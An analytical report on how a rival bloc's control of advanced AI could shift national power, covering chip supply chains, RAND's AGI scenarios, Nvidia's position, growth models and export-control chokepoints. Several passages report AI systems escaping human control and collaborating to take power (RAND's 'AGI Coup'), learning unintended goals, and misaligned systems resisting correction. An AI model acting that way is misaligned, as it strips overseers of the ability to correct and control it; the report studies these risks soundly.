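# If a Rival Bloc Controlled Advanced AI: National Power, a Dominant Western Technology Firm and Public Regret

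## What would it mean for a rival bloc to control advanced AI?

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence systems that are among the most capable available at the time. A few companies design the chips these systems need, even fewer manufacture them, and a small number of laboratories train the leading models. Most of these companies are headquartered in the United States or allied countries. China comes second, with its own chips, models and foreign partners. Since about 2023, analysts of international politics have been asking what would happen if a group of states opposed to the United States took the lead in advanced AI or decided who could use it.

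A bloc here means a group of states that coordinate on AI supply, access or rules, whether or not a treaty binds them. For an American company, the rival bloc is China and the states that side with it. For the Chinese government, it is the American-led group. Chinese buyers already face American export controls, which limit the sale of listed goods abroad and, in AI, apply mainly to chips. The US leads Pax Silica, a non-binding coalition on AI supply chains that dates from December 2025. China initiated the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body, in Shanghai in July 2026.

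"Control" needs more explanation than "bloc" does. Whether a country controls AI depends on which layer of the supply chain one considers and how much control one has in mind. For example, one country can own the best chip factories but train no notable model, while another trains good models on chips bought from an opponent.

### The layers of AI supply

The bottom layer is chip-making equipment, where American allies are strong. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese and American firms supply much of the other equipment in a chip plant. The United States therefore cannot cut China off alone. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, stresses that any policy of denial needs allied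 help and cites American cooperation with Japan and South Korea on semiconductor export controls as a model.

At the next layer, American firms design most AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy calculation in AI, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the most advanced of them. Analysts compare chip makers' output in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing performance. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the leading sellers, lists shipments in the last quarter of 2025 of 2.96 million H100 equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google and 132,000 for Huawei, whose share was about 3 per cent of the total. Such counts rest on estimates. The research group Epoch AI bases its own on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Huawei is the only Chinese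 maker in either count, so China's true share is probably somewhat higher.

American companies also dominate data centres. Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Most of the world's AI computing power is also located in the United States. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal puts the US share of global performance in clusters of AI chips at about 75 per cent as of May 2025 and China's at 15 per cent. China, however, generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

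The United States leads in AI models, and China is second, well ahead of everyone else. Segal counts forty notable American models in 2024, fifteen Chinese and three European, and names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the main sources of innovation. Private investors fund nearly all of the American work. They put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

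Everyday use, the last layer, has no settled leader, and China's prospects look best here. The London policy institute Chatham House divides the AI race into three: a race to the frontier of capability, a race to spread AI through the economy (diffusion), and a race to find uses for it. It judges China and some smaller states better placed in the second and third than in the first. Its analysts suggest that attention could shift to those two races if investors lose faith in the returns on frontier spending. Money and effort could then move towards cheaper open-source models that are good enough for most purposes, and the American advantage in capital would count for less.

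### Four grades of control

The weakest grade of control is parity, in which two sides have systems of about equal ability and neither can deny them to the other. Parity is a loss for a state that used to lead, though it may not sound like control. A third country might welcome it, since it could buy from either side.

The next possible meaning of control is a lead in the best models, where others also have capable systems but the leader's are better. The value of that lead depends on whether a close follower would get most of the benefit anyway, which is unsettled. Pavel and colleagues raise this question about one of their own scenarios and leave it open. They write that being a "fast follower" might be enough to realise what AI has to offer, or that a follower without enough compute might never catch up. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran exercises at RAND in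 which participants advised the US government on its response to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

In a monopoly, nobody but the owner has the capability, and the owner decides who gets access and on what terms. A monopoly on models is hard to keep because a trained model's parameters are software, which an owner can publish and a thief can copy. A discovery that made training cheap would also let many others train their own. The strongest argument that a lead could still become a monopoly is that advanced models may speed up the development of their successors. If they can, and if the work still takes enormous amounts of energy, compute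 and capital, the gap between the leaders and everyone else widens with each round. Segal thinks that in such a world the middle powers, in which he includes the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states, would never catch up. He does not take the premise as given, and notes that many AI researchers doubt it.

Control of a chokepoint differs in kind from the other three. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off. Its holder does not need leading models of its own, and the Netherlands, which has a chokepoint in ASML, does not lead in models. Companies can hold this power too. Segal observes that technology companies could cut weaker countries off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or content rules. However, a supplier that withholds chipmaking machines limits the other side's future capacity,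 and has no simple way to take back chips already installed.

RAND researchers have changed their view of whether AI can be controlled through its supply chain. In *AI and Geopolitics* (2023), Pavel, Ke and colleagues wrote that AI lacks the chokepoints on which nuclear non-proliferation relies, and that data and computing power were widely available to companies large and small. Two years later the lead authors, with a partly different team, treated control of advanced chips as one of the main levers by which a government could keep AGI in few hands. They added that control of the key points in the supply chain may not stop a determined rival, in which case AGI would spread to many actors whatever the export rules.

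These grades can combine. The United States currently leads in models and, with its allies, controls several chokepoints. A rival bloc could reach parity in models while the chokepoints remained, or it could build its own chips and escape the chokepoints without taking the lead.

### RAND's eight scenarios

The RAND report of July 2025 is the most systematic attempt to classify such futures. It defines AGI as powerful AI capable of any intellectual task that humans can perform. The report assumes that AGI is possible and will transform the world, then examines who would gain, so its scenarios are not evidence that AGI is coming.

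Pavel and colleagues began with the published literature, but found little theory in it, so they also drew on statements from industry, journalists and technologists. They drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 semi-structured interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and revised them. They looked for the futures with the largest impact without trying to pick the most likely, reasoning that even a small chance of disaster can call for preparation. They acknowledge that the scenarios may lean towards technical causes, because most of the interviewees were AI experts, and may reflect any blind spots the experts shared.

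The scenarios vary along two axes. The first is centralisation, meaning whether one actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely. Expensive training, strict export controls and tight security favour a single leader, while cheap training or published models favour a close race. The second axis is the geopolitical outcome, which has four values: the United States gains, its adversaries gain, both lose power, or development halts before AGI arrives. There are four partly because the interviewees disliked a plain choice between America "winning" and "losing". The axes also influence each other, since rivalry between states affects how many of them can build AGI.

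| Outcome | Several actors race | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: the US and its allies adopt AGI quickly and together deny adversaries the chips and data for it. | *The New '90s*: Washington takes direct control of development in close partnership with its companies, and foreign rivals trail by more than a year. |
| US adversaries gain | *Cold War 2* | *Authoritarian Advantage* |
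| Both lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI proves cheap, spreads to states, companies and criminals, and overstretches governments. | *The AGI Coup*: AGI systems escape human control, work together and become the dominant power. |
| Development halts | *The Corked Bottle*: after a serious AI accident the powers sign a treaty to restrict AGI, which the US and China both skirt. | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China, afraid of falling behind for good, turns to military escalation, perhaps over Taiwan. |

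Pavel and colleagues mention a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both grow stronger relative to everyone else. They include it in the first two rows because such growth tends to favour one side. The governments of countries that would become relatively weaker, such as Indonesia or Brazil, might well think it should have its own row.

In *Cold War 2* the United States and China are both at the front of AI development, and each uses AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces. America keeps rough parity but loses its clear economic and military edge. The two compete for influence through investment, infrastructure projects and partnerships. The disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea grow more dangerous as autonomous aircraft, ships, submarines and cyber weapons enter service. People on both sides fear that a miscalculation could start a war, but neither government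 believes it can safely slow down. Each tries and fails to deny the other research and resources, and both end up with roughly equivalent AGI. Each also tries to lock other countries into its own systems, and almost no room remains for cooperation on safety.

This scenario depends on two assumptions that are in tension. AGI has to be replicable enough for a credible alternative to the American version to appear, but it also has to remain so expensive in chips, data centres and power that only the largest companies and states can build it. If it were cheaper, more developers would build it and the world would look more like *The Wild Frontier*. The scenario also assumes that the rivalry turns military, as it did in the Cold War, and that differing regulations and safety standards raise the risk of accidents. According to the scenario, greater transparency and unofficial talks between experts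 might lower that risk.

Comparing this scenario with *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads* shows how much depends on export controls. Both begin with several countries, including China, developing AGI. In the coalition scenario, the United States and its allies stay united on export controls and their adversaries fall behind, whereas in this one the controls fail and China catches up. Pavel and colleagues warn that splits among the allies would undermine the coalition scenario, but they do not estimate how likely such splits are.

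*Authoritarian Advantage* is the darker of the two for Washington. In it, AGI suits authoritarian governments, whose central control lets them introduce it fast and contain the disruption. China takes the lead in using AI commercially and integrating it into society, and uses this lead to gain influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure investment and shared compute. Automated surveillance lets authoritarian rulers control information, map human relationships and repress dissidents with near-perfect accuracy. Industrial robots replace low-skilled workers. The United States and its allies are preoccupied with disinformation, unemployment from automation and civil unrest. Washington pulls back from the world and tries to end its dependence on Chinese manufacturing by adopting protectionist policies and bringing factories home, which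 raises costs, slows growth and strains relations with allies whose economies are entangled with China's.

The central assumption is that AGI would fix the old defects of authoritarian rule. Pavel and colleagues recall that many Western thinkers once feared Soviet planning would outperform markets. That fear had proved unfounded by 1991, but they suggest that AI able to process vast amounts of data could change the result. They also emphasize the "dictator's dilemma", in which an autocrat governs on bad information because subordinates tell him what he wants to hear. An AGI adviser, "inherently loyal and presumably truthful", would solve this problem. Democracies would move more slowly because of privacy law, civil liberties and public consultation.

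The loyal AI adviser is the weakest part of the argument. The same report devotes *The AGI Coup* to systems that pursue their own goals, cites experiments in which AI systems learned goals their designers had not intended, and lists the difficulty of aligning AGI with human aims as an uncertainty underlying every scenario. An autocrat would face the same difficulty. A ruler who punishes unwelcome news may also have his engineers train the adviser to withhold it. The argument about surveillance is stronger, because that surveillance would extend systems Chinese authorities already operate.

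The grid classifies *Authoritarian Advantage* under development by a single actor, but China has no monopoly on AGI in the story. Americans also lose jobs to automation, so they evidently have the technology. China's lead is in everyday use, the top layer of the stack described above. This matches the consensus among the RAND experts whom Pavel and colleagues consulted in 2023. They thought that China was very unlikely to produce a major breakthrough, because American private companies innovated better, but that it might do better at building existing technology into its workflows and weapons.

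### A bloc or a single power?

In both RAND scenarios where adversaries gain, the adversary is China, and its relationship with other states is closer to that of a patron with clients than to an alliance of equals. Other states appear as customers for surveillance systems, hosts of infrastructure projects, or countries that one side hopes to lock in. None of them co-develops AGI, holds a chokepoint that China needs, or has a say in who gets access. Russia appears only in the scenario where the democracies win, as one of the countries that restrictions hold back.

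Other published scenarios also focus on China rather than a wider bloc. In "Chinese Surprise", one of the four futures in *AI and Geopolitics*, Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announce a breakthrough that shocks American leaders much as Sputnik did, and no other country is on China's side. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), frames the problem as a contest between two superpowers, and the RAND exercises of Predd and colleagues also focus on the United States and China.

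A true coalition does appear in the appendix to the 2025 report, where Pavel and colleagues reproduce the early scenarios they put to their interviewees. In Version B of a set on governance failures, "one country or a coalition of countries" seizes control of AGI, to the benefit of some nations or regions and not others. The single-sentence scenario names no members, does not explain how they would share the technology, and would fit an American-led coalition as well as a Chinese-led one. None of the eight final scenarios develops a version with a hostile coalition.

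*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a future in which several states share a leading role. Progress stalls when developers run short of high-quality data, American investment stalls too, and Europe builds on open-source models that are smaller, cheaper and better suited to local languages. But this bloc has no hostile aims towards the United States and no means of shutting anyone out.

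The fullest accounts of a multi-state bloc that controls advanced AI come from American authors who wrote about it with approval. In *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*, the United States and the European Union agree on common rules, share a market and deny geopolitical adversaries both AGI and the means to make it. In "U.S. Government Takeover", from the 2023 paper, Washington and select partners such as the United Kingdom monopolise AI computing resources, data centres, advanced algorithms and talent, and other governments start their own programmes for fear of being left behind. A reader in Beijing would recognise both as scenarios in which a rival bloc controls advanced AI. They are also the better guide to how such a bloc might work, because their authors had to think about what the partners contribute.

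A Chinese-led bloc would also have to settle which partners supply chips, energy, data or money, and what they receive in return. The American coalition can draw on Dutch lithography, Japanese materials and Taiwanese manufacturing. Washington would struggle to replace any of these, which gives their suppliers some bargaining power. If China's partners bring mainly markets and energy, they would have less bargaining power, and the bloc would look more like the hierarchy in RAND's scenarios.

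### Nvidia as the example of a dominant Western firm

A rival bloc's effect on a Western company would depend heavily on the company. This report uses Nvidia as its main example because the company dominates one layer of the AI industry, sells to nearly every developer of advanced AI, and depends on governments and foreign suppliers at every step.

Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded Nvidia in 1993 to improve graphics in video games. Its graphics processing units (GPUs) can perform many calculations at once, which also suits AI. In 2006 it introduced CUDA, a software platform that lets programmers use the chips for general computing. Business Standard's *From gaming chips to AI dominance* credits that step with preparing Nvidia for the AI boom. The company now sells networking equipment and complete computing systems as well. Although Nvidia dominates its part of the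 industry, it relies on other companies to manufacture most of its chips.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that revenue. The hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, spent $60.1 billion, a little over half of the total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia's commitments to suppliers stood at $390 billion, up from $119 billion two quarters before, and long-term purchases of memory chips accounted for most of the latest rise. The company forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

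Nvidia's market share depends on the measure. NDTV's *In Numbers, How Nvidia Became The King Of AI Compute Capacity* (2026), drawing on Epoch AI, gives Nvidia 81.2 per cent of worldwide AI chip sales by value in the second quarter of 2026 but 63 per cent of compute capacity, which seems to be counted by chip maker. Google comes second on both, with 9.7 per cent of sales and 25.4 per cent of capacity. Nvidia's high prices explain part of the difference between the two measures. A large customer can reduce its dependence on Nvidia by designing its own chips, as Google has. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, and that its own TPU chips provide almost 4 million of them. Most companies and countries cannot design their own chips, so they depend more heavily on Nvidia.

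Researchers also still rely on Nvidia. The investor Air Street counts the chips that AI papers mention, and its *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026) shows that Nvidia still dominates. The number of papers citing Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213 in a year, and the number citing chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, rose from 251 to 472. These counts are a rough guide to chip use, because companies publish little about how they train their best models and Chinese laboratories may have reasons not to name their hardware.

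Nvidia's market value in late 2026 is a poor baseline for judging what losing a market to a rival bloc would cost, because it fell for other reasons, even though revenue doubled over the same year. It peaked near $5.7 trillion in early October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Falls Behind Alphabet*, and by 20 November had dropped about 41 per cent to some $3.4 trillion, fourth among American companies. Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November after disclosures about personal conduct that breached the company's code, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Before he left, the board had opened an inquiry into claims that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, but said it had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised. CNA's *Nvidia's share slide knocks it below Alphabet in valuation* attributes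 the selling to concern about leadership and about how long AI spending will last.

Unlike most Western AI firms, Nvidia sells hardware and leaves most of the models to its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models, and Google works at almost every layer of the industry. A rival bloc with better models would hurt those three companies first and might still want Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would be the first to suffer if the bloc had good chips of its own. Huawei is Nvidia's counterpart on the other side, a dominant firm that an opposing bloc has already cut off from suppliers. Its volume in the same tables is a small fraction of Nvidia's.

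## How would a lead in AI become power over other states?

Chip shipments, model counts and market shares are evidence of who leads in AI, but a lead is not the same as power over other states. A state has power over another if it can get that state to do what it would otherwise refuse to do, or can ignore that state's demands without much harm to itself. In an August 2026 CNAS report, Jacob Stokes examines how a country might get from an AI lead to this kind of power. He assumes that AGI exists or soon will, defining it fairly loosely as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. He argues that a state with AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, influence and military strength.

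Stokes argues that a lead in AGI becomes national power only if AGI can carry out specific tasks that are valuable to the state, and do so cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. He accepts that converting a lead into power will sometimes prove unworkable. He proposes five mechanisms that could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over AI systems, and downstream political effects. Loss of control and political upheaval could easily leave the leading state weaker than before.

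### Growth

AI can do work that people used to do or that used to be too expensive, which raises output. A government can tax the extra output and spend the money on weapons, foreign loans or more data centres. Its home market also becomes more valuable to foreign exporters, so a threat to close it is more effective.

How quickly this changes the balance between states depends on the difference in growth rates. Consider a bloc that produces 20 per cent of world output, roughly China's share once economists adjust for differences in prices. Let s be its share. The ratio of the bloc's output to everyone else's is s/(1−s), which starts at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the bloc grows continuously at a rate g and the rest of the world at a rate r, then after t years

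s/(1−s) = 0.25·e^((g−r)t)

The bloc produces half of world output when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 4/(g−r) years, or about 1.39 divided by the difference in growth rates. The results below assume that the rest of the world grows at 3 per cent a year.

| Bloc's annual growth | Years until it has half of world output | Its share after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69 | 25% |
| 10% | 20 | 42% |
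| 15% | 12 | 60% |
| 25% | 6 | 87% |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has predicted American growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and some of his peers predict much higher growth. Most economists expect far less. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves extremely bullish about AI's capabilities but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. At 5 per cent, the bloc would have a quarter of world output after 15 years, about the share the United States has now. A country with that share is very influential, but other large states can and do refuse its demands.

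The main reason for the lower estimates is that most production needs many different tasks, and the slow ones hold back the rest. The Stanford economist Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, calls these slow tasks "weak links". American output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links, but he expects this to take decades. (He has since taken leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.) *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article by an Oxford academic in The Korea Times, gives a simpler calculation. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, so doubling their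 productivity would raise total output by only 20 per cent. In the worked example, a one-off gain of that size would raise the bloc's share of world output from 20 to 23 per cent.

Even if the bloc does grow at 10 per cent, its gains depend on how long others take to copy its technology. If the rest of the world copies it after five years and then grows at the same rate, the bloc's share of world output stops rising at 26 per cent. With a ten-year delay, it stops at about a third. At 25 per cent growth, the bloc ends up with 28 per cent after a two-year delay and 43 per cent after a five-year delay. It reaches half of world output only if it can keep its technology from everyone else for twenty years at 10 per cent growth, or six years at 25 per cent. These estimates favour the bloc, since countries that copy have often grown faster than the country they copied from, as Japan and later China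 did relative to the United States. If the others caught up completely, the bloc's share would return to roughly 20 per cent.

Trade also narrows the gap, because countries that buy the leader's AI services grow faster too. If those purchases raised growth in the rest of the world from 3 to 5 per cent, a bloc growing at 10 per cent would need 28 years to reach half of world output. The bloc could refuse to sell, but would lose revenue and imports. If a break in trade cut its output by a third and everyone else's by a tenth, it would need about four extra years. A bloc growing at 25 per cent would lose little more than one year, so cutting off trade makes sense only for a leader that is already growing extraordinarily fast. Importing countries could also respond to the leader's exports with tariffs, which would slow its growth. In *The China Shock in the AI Era*, the economist Yasheng Huang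 points out that Chinese exports have surged without a comparable rise in imports, and warns that AI could widen the gap between what the world produces and what it can buy.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative piece from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reaches a more dramatic result by dropping the assumption of constant growth rates. Once AI and robots can do all work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, who make more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Forethought represents this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and the one that starts out largest eventually produces almost everything.

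This argument counts economies that trade freely as one. If the other 80 per cent of the world economy traded as a unit and had the same technology as the 20 per cent bloc, it would grow four times as fast. Forethought therefore concludes that a country or bloc must already have more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. It thinks an AI lead might raise a country's share that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States from 25 to about 70 per cent. That figure makes sense if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, and on the same basis a bloc that began at 20 per cent would reach about two-thirds. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, so an American-led bloc meets Forethought's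 condition today, whereas a Chinese-led one would first have to win a long lead by other means.

Forethought considers imitation the most serious objection to its own argument, and is unsure whether the argument survives it. OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing the model with a graph of its performance. Customers who pay for access to a model can train their own on its outputs (distillation), and anyone who buys a chip or a robot can take it apart. The leader's own companies would also compete to sell abroad. Forethought imagines American AI teaching workers in German factories to build better robots, so that those robots, and the next generation they build, are in Germany. A government determined to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid many of these sales and accept lower output at home. Forethought thinks a coalition might do this to shut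 out countries it regards as hostile, and that the most likely one is an American-led bloc extending its present export controls.

Poor countries may find imitation harder than Forethought's German example suggests. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, argues that robot owners will get rich, while countries that hoped to grow by exporting goods made with cheap labour will lose that route. Capital would also flow towards the leaders. A rival bloc's poorer members could therefore fall behind even as its core industrial economy kept up.

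*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models when one bloc's lead in AI over another grows and when it fades. It tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. The gaps shrink as the follower learns. They widen if using AI produces data that improves it and better AI then encourages wider use. In the simplest version, with plentiful hardware and no self-improving AI, the lead grows if βρ > λₓλ_z, where β is how strongly use improves AI, ρ is how strongly better AI increases use, and the λ terms are the rates at which the leads in quality and use decay by themselves. In one illustration, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both leads decay by about 0.2 a year. This gives 0.81 against 0.04, so the gap widens rapidly even though the follower copies quickly.

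Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The two blocs converged in about a fifth of them. In 2,024, about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. These proportions depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is. One setting governs whether better AI directly speeds up the improvement of AI, and it does so across five-eighths of the setting's range. The hundredfold gap appeared in 1,942 of the roughly 2,500 simulations where AI sped up its own improvement, and in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners can deploy it reliably. His simulations are best read as evidence about which assumption matters most. In them, a lead seldom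 turns into economic dominance unless AI accelerates its own development.

### Influence over information

A state could use advanced AI to write propaganda, tailor it to each audience and post it at a scale human staff could not manage. It could also gain influence more quietly if people abroad came to rely on its AI assistants for news and answers. To counter this second kind of influence, CNAS recommends that Washington limit the reach of "authoritarian digital infrastructure" and offer other countries alternatives compatible with democracy.

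The first route, persuasion, is easier to evaluate. CSIS's *Channeling Augustus*, a Washington think tank's essay on offensive information operations, argues that persuasion depends on who receives a message and when. AI agents could help by identifying which accounts in a country post meaningful content, on which platforms, to whom, and with how much influence. But China, Russia and Iran censor and wall off much of what their citizens see, so persuasive messages may never reach them.

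This obstacle would limit an American lead in persuasive AI more than a Chinese one, because China has the Great Firewall while platforms in Europe, Latin America and the United States are open. A rival bloc would gain more from a given lead through this mechanism than through any of the other four. Governments under attack would still keep some advantages at home, especially in wartime, because they control the armed forces and decide what military information to release and when. The Cairo Review's *The War over Wartime Narratives* describes this state control persisting alongside rapid growth in AI-made propaganda. Stokes's cost condition also applies. States already produce propaganda cheaply, so AI would affect foreign policy only if it persuaded noticeably better or reached people whom existing methods miss.

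### Military capability

The most ambitious claims about an AI lead concern war. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by researchers and company leaders and calls one cluster of them the "dominance doctrine". Its proponents expect AI systems to begin doing AI research themselves, so that a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader would then use its systems to develop and operate new weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms, cyber weapons able to disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. These could let it neutralise its opponents with little harm to itself and stop their AI programmes for good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is one of the main sources, writes that a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

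The second step is hardest against states that have nuclear weapons, because an opponent that can still retaliate has little reason to give in. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This requires an industrial explosion as well as clever designs, so the military argument depends on the growth argument and shares its difficulties. A country that could design a superb interceptor but built it at ordinary speed would give its rivals years to respond. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a commentary on Amodei's case for staying ahead of China, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances are left out. He adds that if AI were powerful enough to make these irrelevant, one would also have to explain why its owners could still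 control it.

Analysts who expect less from military AI tend to compare it with earlier information technologies. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, argues that AGI would be "additive" to international security and would probably follow the path of other innovations that do not themselves destroy things. On this view, AI would improve intelligence, planning and targeting in existing armed forces, and its value would depend on their quality, so a rich state with a large navy would gain more than a poor one with the same AI model.

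Even those closest to the technology are uncertain how a lead in AI would become power over other states. For a paper on international security, OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders about deterrence, the resources behind national power and the ability of states to adapt. The central theme was "deep technical uncertainty", so deep that the possible futures were often incompatible with one another. That uncertainty might make a general reluctant to rely on an AI advantage, while a rival might fear the advantage long before it existed. Whether that fear would lead rivals to sabotage or preventive war is a separate question from whether the weapons would work.

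### Loss of control and political effects at home

A lead in AI could weaken a state that lost control of its systems. A government that believes it is ahead has a reason to put AI into its armed forces, ministries and power grid sooner than others do, and the state that had deployed AI most widely would have the most to lose. If the systems have learned a goal their designers didn't intend, this may not become apparent until they are in real use. In a separate report on misalignment, CNAS (2026) argues that errors of this sort compound. An unreliable logistics program wastes some fuel and may correct itself, but a misaligned one keeps optimising for the wrong thing and is more likely to counteract attempts to correct it.

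How far a loss of control changes the balance of power depends on where the damage falls. A failure inside one country's military would help its rivals. A system that spread across networks worldwide would hurt everyone, and the leader might not be the worst affected. Proponents of the dominance doctrine assume that operators will keep control of superintelligent systems, and Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the point on which proponents disagree with those who expect human extinction. The case for decisive military advantage therefore needs to explain why control would hold, since the extreme capability that would give the advantage also makes losing control so dangerous.

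At home, the extra output from AI could strengthen a government by paying for pensions and public services, but job losses could turn voters against it. The Korea Times article cites an Oxford estimate that up to half of jobs in the United States and Britain are vulnerable to automation, and adds that electricity demand from data centres could keep inflation and interest rates high. American voters have already slowed the construction on which a lead depends. Huang counts forty local ballot measures on data centres in the 2026 midterm elections, most of them with large majorities for tighter limits. Amadori and colleagues also doubt whether the winner of an AI race could keep its own society stable.

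RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario assumes that China would handle such disruption better than a democracy. By contrast, Noahpinion's *Why I’m becoming a China bear*, by an economics blogger who had long expected China to become the dominant power, argues that China's system suits an era of production that AI is ending and that the country does not adapt well when everything changes. The blogger also sees China's politics turning inward under Xi Jinping. There is little evidence for either claim yet, because no country has been through a disruption of this size. China's ability to build infrastructure quickly is well documented, but an authoritarian government can build power stations more easily than it can manage tens of millions of displaced office workers.

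### Coercion through chokepoints

All five mechanisms lie mostly in the future, but governments have already used another form of pressure, withholding supplies. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how this works. Much of the world's money, data and trade runs through a few hubs, because networks tend to grow around whoever is already largest. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. This kind of coercion requires that the target have no easy way around the hub and that the government have laws and agencies that can command the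 companies that run it.

The American controls on chips meet both requirements. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Most of the factories involved are outside its territory, so it relied on the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods that foreign plants make with American software or tools. Chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea cannot easily do without those tools. The Netherlands and Japan added their own limits on equipment in 2023. Washington's original aim was to hold back Chinese computing and military power, and it did not offer to lift the controls in return for concessions.

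The effect of the controls is disputed. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, claims that the American lead in frontier models has fallen from more than a year to two or three months despite the controls. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. The controls seem to have limited China's supply of chips more than the quality of its models, which fits its small share of the world's AI computing power. A state with good models and few chips can score well on benchmarks but still struggle to run AI across its whole economy.

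China has a hub of its own in rare earths, a group of seventeen metals. Some are used in the strong magnets that electric motors, drones and missiles need. Several countries mine rare earths, but China does about 90 per cent of the refining and makes a similar share of the magnets. In April 2025, days after the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and related magnets. Within weeks, car makers in the United States, Europe and Japan had to halt some production. In October 2025 Beijing announced much wider rules, modelled on the American ones. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. Officials would also review case by case any licence application connected with advanced chips or with AI of potential military use.

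President Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 per cent. After he and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, Beijing suspended the new rules for a year. Washington also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China thus won relief from an American technology control while it was behind in chips and, by most measures, in models. A rival bloc could put pressure on the United States even if the United States led in AI.

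Using a chokepoint encourages others to find substitutes. After China interrupted rare-earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and reduced its dependence on Chinese supply from about 90 to about 60 per cent over the following decade. China has likewise spent enormous sums on its own chip industry since 2022. Rare-earth refining is dirty and unprofitable more than it is difficult, so Western governments can probably replace China's refining sooner than China can replace ASML's lithography machines.

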